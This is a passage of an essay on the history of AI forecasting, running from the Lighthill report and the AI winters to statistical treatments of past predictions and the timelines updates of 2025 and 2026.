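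- **C, computer-based study of the central nervous system:** models of the brain and behaviour that scientists can check against experiments.

Lighthill found respectable but disappointing progress in A and C, and much less in B. He singled out one general cause of the disappointments, "failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion". General methods worked in small artificial worlds and broke down as the amount of knowledge grew. Programs succeeded when people had built in detailed knowledge of one subject.

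Lighthill's best example was DENDRAL, a program that works out a molecule's structure from its mass spectrum, a measurement of the fragments into which it breaks. Donald Michie, founder of the Edinburgh group, reviewed the program's results in *Nature*. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) lists one compound whose atoms could fit together in 11,428,365 ways. DENDRAL cut these to 22,366 using the mass spectrum and its stored knowledge of chemistry, and to one using a second kind of measurement. This is an impressive way to avoid the combinatorial explosion, but none of the chemistry helps a program play chess or translate Russian. Dreyfus had reached a similar view of general methods through more philosophical arguments.

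Lighthill was also unhappy about the forecasts he was still hearing. "Able and respected scientists" had written to him that possibilities in the 1980s included "an all-purpose intelligence on a human-scale knowledge base", and had written of "awe-inspiring possibilities" from machine intelligence that would exceed human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill called these statements predictions, although he paraphrased the first as only a possibility. He printed neither the letters nor the writers' names, so the passage is better evidence of the mood in 1972 than of what any particular person forecast.

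### The replies

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, answered that B should stand for basic research. Its aim was to find out what mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour, whether or not they were useful or resembled the brain. Lighthill had also tentatively suggested that men might build robots to compensate for being unable to give birth. Sutherland replied that a scientist's unconscious motives are irrelevant to the value of the work.

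Michie objected that Lighthill had not asked the leading Americans for their opinions, although the United States supported at least twenty times as much AI research as Britain. The other two commentators agreed with Lighthill more. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, largely accepted his conclusions, and Christopher Longuet-Higgins of Edinburgh accepted his criticism of AI as technology but valued AI as a way to study human thought. Even Sutherland, Lighthill's strongest critic, wrote that Britain had little first-class basic AI research and that much of the British work was about seven years behind the main American laboratories. Michie disputed this, but a funder looking for savings could have used Sutherland's assessment to justify cuts.

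In June 1973 Lighthill debated his findings at the Royal Institution with Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory, and the BBC televised it. The following March, in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy (1974) complained that Lighthill's three categories left out what should be AI's main scientific activity, studying information and problem solving independently of applications and of how brains work. He also said that AI researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning.

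McCarthy was right that researchers had not overlooked the problem, as the Logic Theorist's heuristics show. But much of Lighthill's diagnosis still holds, because some researchers had underestimated the problem. McCarthy conceded that a few people had been "briefly over-optimistic" about general heuristics for proving theorems.

McCarthy went on to criticise his own field under the heading "Did We Deserve It?". He complained that too many papers announced that a computer had done something new without explaining how. Inventors of general schemes for intelligence had published predictions with timescales, and he wished they would express their hopes "in a more guarded form". He had not always been guarded himself. Muehlhauser cites the roboticist Hans Moravec's later claim that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade.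 McCarthy had also bet £250 on better computer chess by 1978, and he lost.

The damage in Britain was serious, though accounts of its extent differ. An overview published with the *Lighthill Report* describes a "massive loss of confidence" that lasted almost a decade among the academic establishment, including the funding body, but says that research continued. A history quoted by Muehlhauser says that the government ended support for AI in all but two universities. The next attempt at a major programme began with a review meeting in September 1982, which led to AI's share of Alvey, a national computing programme.

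### Lighthill's own forecast

Lighthill also looked 25 years ahead, to about 1997. He expected work in A to move closer to industry and work in C closer to psychology and neurobiology. He thought B would lose prestige and then money, and that AI would split apart. He also reported a general view that it was unrealistic to expect, in the 20th century, highly general systems that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge.

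The last of these held up. Language models are general and do learn, but they came after 2000, and Lighthill had declined to speculate beyond that year. He was also right that specialised programs would do best for a while. Muehlhauser quotes Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher and historian of the field, as saying that AI shifted from general problem solvers to expert programs in the 1970s.

But the field did not split, and category B did not fade away. Chess belonged to B, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, at the end of the 25 years. The way it won partly fit Lighthill's view of chess programs. He had written that "the intelligence contribution is human" and that the computer supplied speed and reliability.

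Britain is a poor place to test the forecast about B, because Lighthill was advising the body that funded the research. If a funder cuts a line of work after reading that it will lose its funding, the prediction has partly caused its own success. The United States is a fairer test, and overall funding there seems to have held up.

### What 67 computer scientists expected in 1972

The letters to Lighthill came from people he did not name, and the founders' forecasts came from a handful of famous men. A poll taken in 1972 gives a broader view. It covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. Michie published the results as a graph, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. Muehlhauser takes the percentages from Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact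 of artificial intelligence on society*:

| Expected wait for adult human-level machines | Dates implied | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | By 1992 | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 1992–2022 | 32% |
| More than 50 years | After 2022 | 42% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. AI Impacts writes that almost all respondents expected to wait more than twenty years, but the first row shows that 27% did not.

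Many researchers were less optimistic than the field's famous forecasters. Simon expected machines capable of any human work by 1980, while about three-quarters of these respondents expected to wait until after 1992. The typical respondent was still too optimistic. The first two groups make up 59%, so the median lies in the middle group, which expected a wait of 20 to 50 years. If that group's answers are spread evenly across the 30 years, the median wait is 20 + 30 × (50 − 27)/32, or about 42 years, which gives a date of around 2014. Every group except the most cautious one missed its deadline.

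Participants in the poll were also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. According to Michie, about half of those who answered thought it negligible, most of the others thought it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming".

### Expert systems and the second winter

By the early 1980s companies were making money from expert systems, programs that use the knowledge of human specialists to solve one narrow kind of problem. DENDRAL had worked in much the same way. The first commercial success, R1, helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure orders for new computers. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, estimate that R1 was saving the company $40 million a year by 1986. The chemical firm DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development.

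In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The United States responded with a research consortium, and Britain with the Alvey programme. Russell and Norvig estimate that the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

Older researchers had seen something like this before. In 1982 Patrick Winston of MIT told *Fortune* he worried that a fad would produce "romantic expectations" and then great disappointment. Two years later Drew McDermott opened a panel of senior AI scientists by describing "deep unease" among colleagues who had been in the field for more than about four years. He urged them to prevent an "AI Winter" by "disciplining ourselves and educating the public". Muehlhauser traces the term to this panel, which took place near the height of the boom.

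The downturn began around 1987. The market for Lisp machines, the specialised computers on which many companies developed AI programs, collapsed as cheaper general-purpose workstations undercut them. Many expert-system companies failed in the following years, and Japan's project wound down in the early 1990s without producing anything like human-level AI. The timing was uneven, and by Russell and Norvig's figures the industry as a whole was still worth billions in 1988.

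### How to read the two winters

Some histories date the first AI winter to about 1973, when the US defence research agency DARPA reduced its AI funding and Lighthill's survey appeared, but Nilsson calls roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". He grants that Lighthill, and a US law that pushed DARPA towards military applications, caused difficulties for basic research, but he says the promise of applications kept up overall funding from government and industry. The computer scientist Danny Hillis likewise recalled "explosive growth" at MIT's AI laboratory in 1974, though within a few years the problems there were "looking more difficult".

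These accounts are consistent if the 1970s winter was limited to parts of the field. It was severe in British AI and in American machine translation. According to Russell and Norvig, funding for neural networks also dwindled to almost nothing after Minsky and Papert published a book in 1969 proving limits on simple versions. Elsewhere in American AI, money shifted towards applications. Confidence in human-level AI fell much more widely than funding did. The histories that Muehlhauser read all seemed to agree that by the early to mid-1970s most researchers had begun to see how hard the problem was.

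Muehlhauser thinks the AI hype of the 1980s was mainly about narrow commercial systems, not human-level AI. The 1982 *Fortune* article opened with the question of whether researchers were on the threshold of a breakthrough to genuine intelligence, but most of it described how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. A search for published forecasts found only three individual predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three were extrapolations from the growth of computing power and had little to do with expert systems.

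That search may have missed much. Muehlhauser warns that the people who ran it came from one social network and might have found other forecasts if they had belonged to a different one. The Fifth Generation project fits his reading least well, because it promised "intelligent computers" in ten years, although that phrase need not mean machines that can do everything people can. He is still probably right. Investors in the 1980s lost money mostly on products meant to configure computers or advise specialists, so the second winter is good evidence of commercial overconfidence but only weak evidence of another failed timeline for human-level AI.

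## What forecasters infer from the record

When someone predicts a date for human-level AI, people often reply that experts have been giving such dates since the 1950s. This reply takes the outside view, which means forecasting from the outcomes of similar past cases (the reference class) without modelling the details of the present one. A couple planning a new kitchen take the outside view if they ask how long their neighbours' kitchens took. Armstrong and colleagues cite evidence that the method improves forecasts in at least some fields.

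The cautionary argument about AI has two premises and a conclusion:

- Experts have forecast human-level AI too early before.
- Today's forecasts resemble theirs.
- So people should discount today's forecasts.

Discounting forecasts of human-level AI could mean expecting it later than the forecasters do, or just being less sure of the date. The evidence for being less sure is much stronger.

### Ninety-five forecasts

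The main quantitative study is Armstrong and Sotala (2012), *How We’re Predicting AI*. It uses 257 predictions published since 1950, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, had collected. Ninety-five gave a timeline for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. He labelled 62 of these predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert. The non-experts included journalists, writers and amateurs.

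Twenty-one expert forecasts (34%) and 13 non-expert forecasts (39%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The predicted dates also varied widely. Armstrong and colleagues later reported a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts, excluding dates beyond 2100. Fifteen forecasts had already failed, and their predicted waits followed much the same pattern as those of the rest.

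Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do badly. Research on expert judgement finds that people do best at repetitive tasks where they soon learn whether they were right, and nobody forecasting human-level AI had that kind of feedback. They also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, which counts against the theory.

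The wide spread of forecasts is the most solid result, since two forecasts fifty years apart can't both be nearly right. The comparison between experts and non-experts is less solid. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) warns that errors in the analysis put the comparison in doubt, and that non-experts' forecasts might resemble experts' because the non-experts had asked experts.

The sample is also a problem. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) examined a related collection of 65 forecasts and found that about 70% came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, who made only five of them, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and the people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser was right not to draw strong conclusions from the pattern, because a cluster of answers around twenty years may reflect the views of that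 circle of futurists more than those of AI experts.

AI Impacts tried to estimate how much too early such forecasts tend to be. It put the effect of people choosing to publish short forecasts at less than a decade, and the effect of optimists becoming experts at around two decades. These are rough guesses. If the two effects add, correcting for them moves Simon's 1980 deadline to between 2000 and 2010, which was still too early.

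### Why every failure so far was early

The record has a deeper flaw, which statisticians call censoring. Until human-level AI exists, the only forecasts known to be wrong are those that predicted it too early.

If 100 people in 1960 had each predicted a different year from 1961 to 2060 for the arrival of human-level AI, fifty of them could have been proved wrong by the end of 2010, all for choosing too early a date. A historian might have concluded that AI forecasters were hopeless optimists. If human-level AI had then arrived in 2011, one person would have been right and the other 49 would have chosen too late a date. The group would have appeared biased towards early dates for fifty years, even though it was not.

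Simon and Minsky were still wrong, but a string of failed early predictions isn't enough to show that forecasters generally expect AI too soon. That requires a full set of forecasts, including those whose dates haven't passed, and the 1972 poll is the best early example. Its median forecast was around 2014, so if human-level AI arrived in 2030, 58 years after the poll, the typical respondent would have been about 16 years too early.

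### Forecasting from the failures alone

A forecaster who ignores past predictions and uses only the fact that human-level AI has not yet arrived can estimate its chance of arriving with Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession. The rule treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and starts by assuming that every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *n* failed years, the chance that the next year also fails is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Multiplying these chances over the next *m* years cancels most of the terms and leaves (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1), so the chance of at least one success is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

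Laplace's rule of succession can estimate the chance of human-level AI from the number of years that have passed without it. After seventy such years, counted from the Dartmouth workshop in 1956, the rule gives a chance of 10/81, or about 12%, for the next ten years. That estimate seems modest, but in 1957, after one year, the rule would have given 10/12, or 83%, which is bolder than anything Simon said about machines in general.

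Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, attributes the problem with Laplace's rule of succession to its starting assumption, which implies a 50% chance of success in the first year. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast. The rule's estimates also depend on an arbitrary choice of trial length. Before any failures, the estimated chance of success within ten years is 91% if each trial lasts a year and 99% if each lasts a month.

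Davidson's repair is to start lower. If the chance in the first year is 1/*N*, then in the simplest version of his model it falls to 1/(*N* + *n*) after *n* failures, and the chance of success within *m* more years is *m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1). Laplace's rule is the special case where *N* is 2. Applying the formula to the same two dates gives:

| Chance in the first year | Forecast in 1957 for the next ten years | Forecast in 2026 for the next ten years |
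|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 83% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 9.1% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

Past failures matter less to a forecaster who started with a low estimate of the chance of success. Someone who expected in 1956 that human-level AI would take centuries has learned almost nothing from seventy years without it. Davidson therefore concludes that the failure so far is not strong evidence against human-level AI arriving soon. A forecaster who put the chance of it arriving by 2036 below about 5% would mostly be relying on a belief that it was always going to be extremely hard.

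Davidson took the starting chance from other reference classes, one of which was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He listed 11 examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. This figure leaves out projects still under way, since they have no completion time yet. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle, and called all of his arguments for it fairly weak.

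Counting calendar years also treats 1960 as being as promising as 2030, although researchers in 1960 had very little computing power. Davidson tried defining a trial as a fixed percentage increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI systems. A tenfold increase then counts the same whether it takes two years or twenty. Because he expected computing power to grow quickly, many trials fell in the years just ahead, and his central estimate for 2036 rose from 4% to 15%. His overall estimate, which combined several versions, was about 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

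One reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explainer of the report, called the framework useless because there is no clear-cut "first trial". Davidson had already answered a similar objection by arguing that the trials need not be real, because the inputs drive the results and other models give similar answers. A more serious limitation, which he conceded, is that the framework leaves out all evidence about how close AI is and how quickly it is improving. He meant the result as a starting point for people to update, and a lot of relevant evidence has appeared since 2021.

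### Which past cases count

Much of the disagreement is about which reference class to use. If today's timelines belong with past AI forecasts, people should distrust them. If AI belongs with ambitious research projects, Davidson's 8% is a reasonable starting point. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, grouped AI with the many exponential trends in computing and got much earlier dates. All three approaches use the outside view, and Armstrong and colleagues observe that people rarely justify grouping their examples together. They also see an implicit outside view in the Dartmouth proposal. Its signatories had a long record of turning complex problems into simple models that worked, and intelligence looked like another such problem.

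Armstrong and colleagues suggest testing a historical pattern by asking whether it would have survived if history had gone slightly differently. The economist Robin Hanson predicted an AI revolution from the spacing of earlier revolutions, such as those in farming and industry. But the industrial revolution might have come later if Europe had lacked coal, so the spacing looks accidental. Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips, passes the test much better because it seems to require little more than a functioning market economy. That makes the trend in computing trustworthy, but it doesn't show at what point on the curve human-level AI would arrive.

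Extrapolating from computing power works only if effort is all that remains. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", where hard work and money will reliably reach the goal, from insight, which requires a new idea. People can predict grind fairly well. Both papers used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of insight. Nobody knew how to estimate when someone would prove it, and if AI was a problem of that kind, its timelines needed much larger error bars.

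A mathematician found the proof with an AI model in November 2026. Hardly anyone had predicted this, so the example still illustrates unpredictability. But if companies can get mathematical insight by buying computing power, some problems of insight become problems of grind, which blurs the distinction between the two. Mathematics is a favourable case because a computer can check every step of a formal proof. Any ideas still missing from AI itself may be harder to test.

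### Forecasts that proved too late

Censoring affects narrower milestones less, because many have now happened. In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 AI scientists when machines would reach 32 such milestones. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, scored the answers in 2023 and found six too early and six too late, a good result. The answers about human-level AI were much less impressive. The median answer was 2061 for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 for when they could do so for every occupation.

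Grace repeated the survey in 2022. This time nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast and none came later. None could have been late yet, because the earliest median date was 2024 and Alexander was writing in 2023. Still, eight of the nine early arrivals fell outside the experts' 90% confidence intervals, and some had happened before the survey. Its respondents expected a machine good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although a machine had already beaten a champion in 2019. Three months after the survey, ChatGPT reached five more milestones, which the experts had expected to take four to ten years.

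The typical milestone date moved back by three years in the six years between the two surveys. Alexander's explanation is that people choose a wait that sounds reasonable and repeat it whenever someone asks. This habit would explain errors in both directions, since a forecaster who always answers "twenty years" will be too early when progress is slow and too late when it is fast. The early failures would then reflect poor information more than incurable optimism.

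In mathematics, forecasters expected progress later than it came, the opposite of Simon's error. The last two surveys of researchers in the table are from 2023 and December 2024. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) and VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* describe the first, which covered 2,778 people. Todd (2026) cites the second in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

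| Survey | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Theorems publishable in top journals | 2066 |
| 2022 | Theorems publishable in top journals | 2037 |
| 2023 | Theorems publishable in top journals | About 2045 |
| 2023 | A long-unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2050 |
| 2024 | An unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 |

AI had done all of this by the autumn of 2026. The 2016 panel expected publishable theorems to take fifty years, but they took ten at most. Simon had predicted an important theorem within ten years, and it took at least 39. The panel should be judged at least as harshly as Simon. In November 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) still put the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at only 60%. Todd's estimate was 7% by the end of 2027. He credits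 Eric Schmidt with predicting the progress in July 2025, a forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

Todd found the same pattern across most of the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, as what they promised in six months took six to 18 months. Todd mainly scored benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) and company revenue, where AI has done well. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now.

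### How forecasters use the record in 2025 and 2026

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. In the group's own assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Most other forecasts of the period, by contrast, underestimated the pace of progress.

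The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The largest change came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an 11-week study of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR estimated that since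 October 2025 the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined benchmark score. METR guessed that AI now accounts for about 80% of the extra speed. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which fits the forecasters' estimate that AI has sped up progress 1.7-fold. Even under their most aggressive model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

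The forecasters deserve credit for reporting how badly their model had done, but their new forecast relies on limited evidence. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how hard the test questions were assumed to be, and the low end would mean hardly any acceleration. The public report omits key evidence that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. The forecasters also ran several simple extrapolations, which mostly pointed to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Several of these use data about Anthropic, so their agreement is less reassuring.

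Other forecasters conclude that predictions should be precise and include intermediate steps that could fail sooner. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave Anthropic's forecast about a 6% chance of coming true. Its author praised the company for making a prediction at all, but wanted a more precise one with such steps. Simon's chess prediction was precise, but his forecast that machines could do any human work by 1980 had no intermediate steps.

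### What Simon lacked

In 1957 Simon had only a handful of working programs and no measure of how quickly they were improving. Today's forecasters have years of scores on the same tests, and they find out within months whether they were wrong. Todd, for instance, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% a year early and 94% by September. He had assumed that the faster progress since 2024 might fade, and says his forecasts improved once he corrected this. Armstrong and Sotala thought AI forecasters lacked such feedback, so having it now weakens the premise that today's forecasts resemble the old ones.

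Forecasters get feedback on the milestones, but getting from those to a forecast of human-level AI still takes judgement. METR's "time horizon", a popular measure, rates AI by how long the hardest coding tasks it can manage would take a person. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) used it in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* to forecast when coding will be automated, but admitted that nobody knows what time horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would. Forecasters also disagree about how sharply the trend will bend upwards, which can shift the date a great deal.

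Benchmarks could also mislead because most of the tests behind METR's combined score have clear goals and checkable answers, and AI may improve faster on such tasks than on work whose quality is hard to judge. Forecasters now have a far better curve to extrapolate than Simon and Newell did, but they are still using results from measurable tasks to predict performance on work they can't measure.
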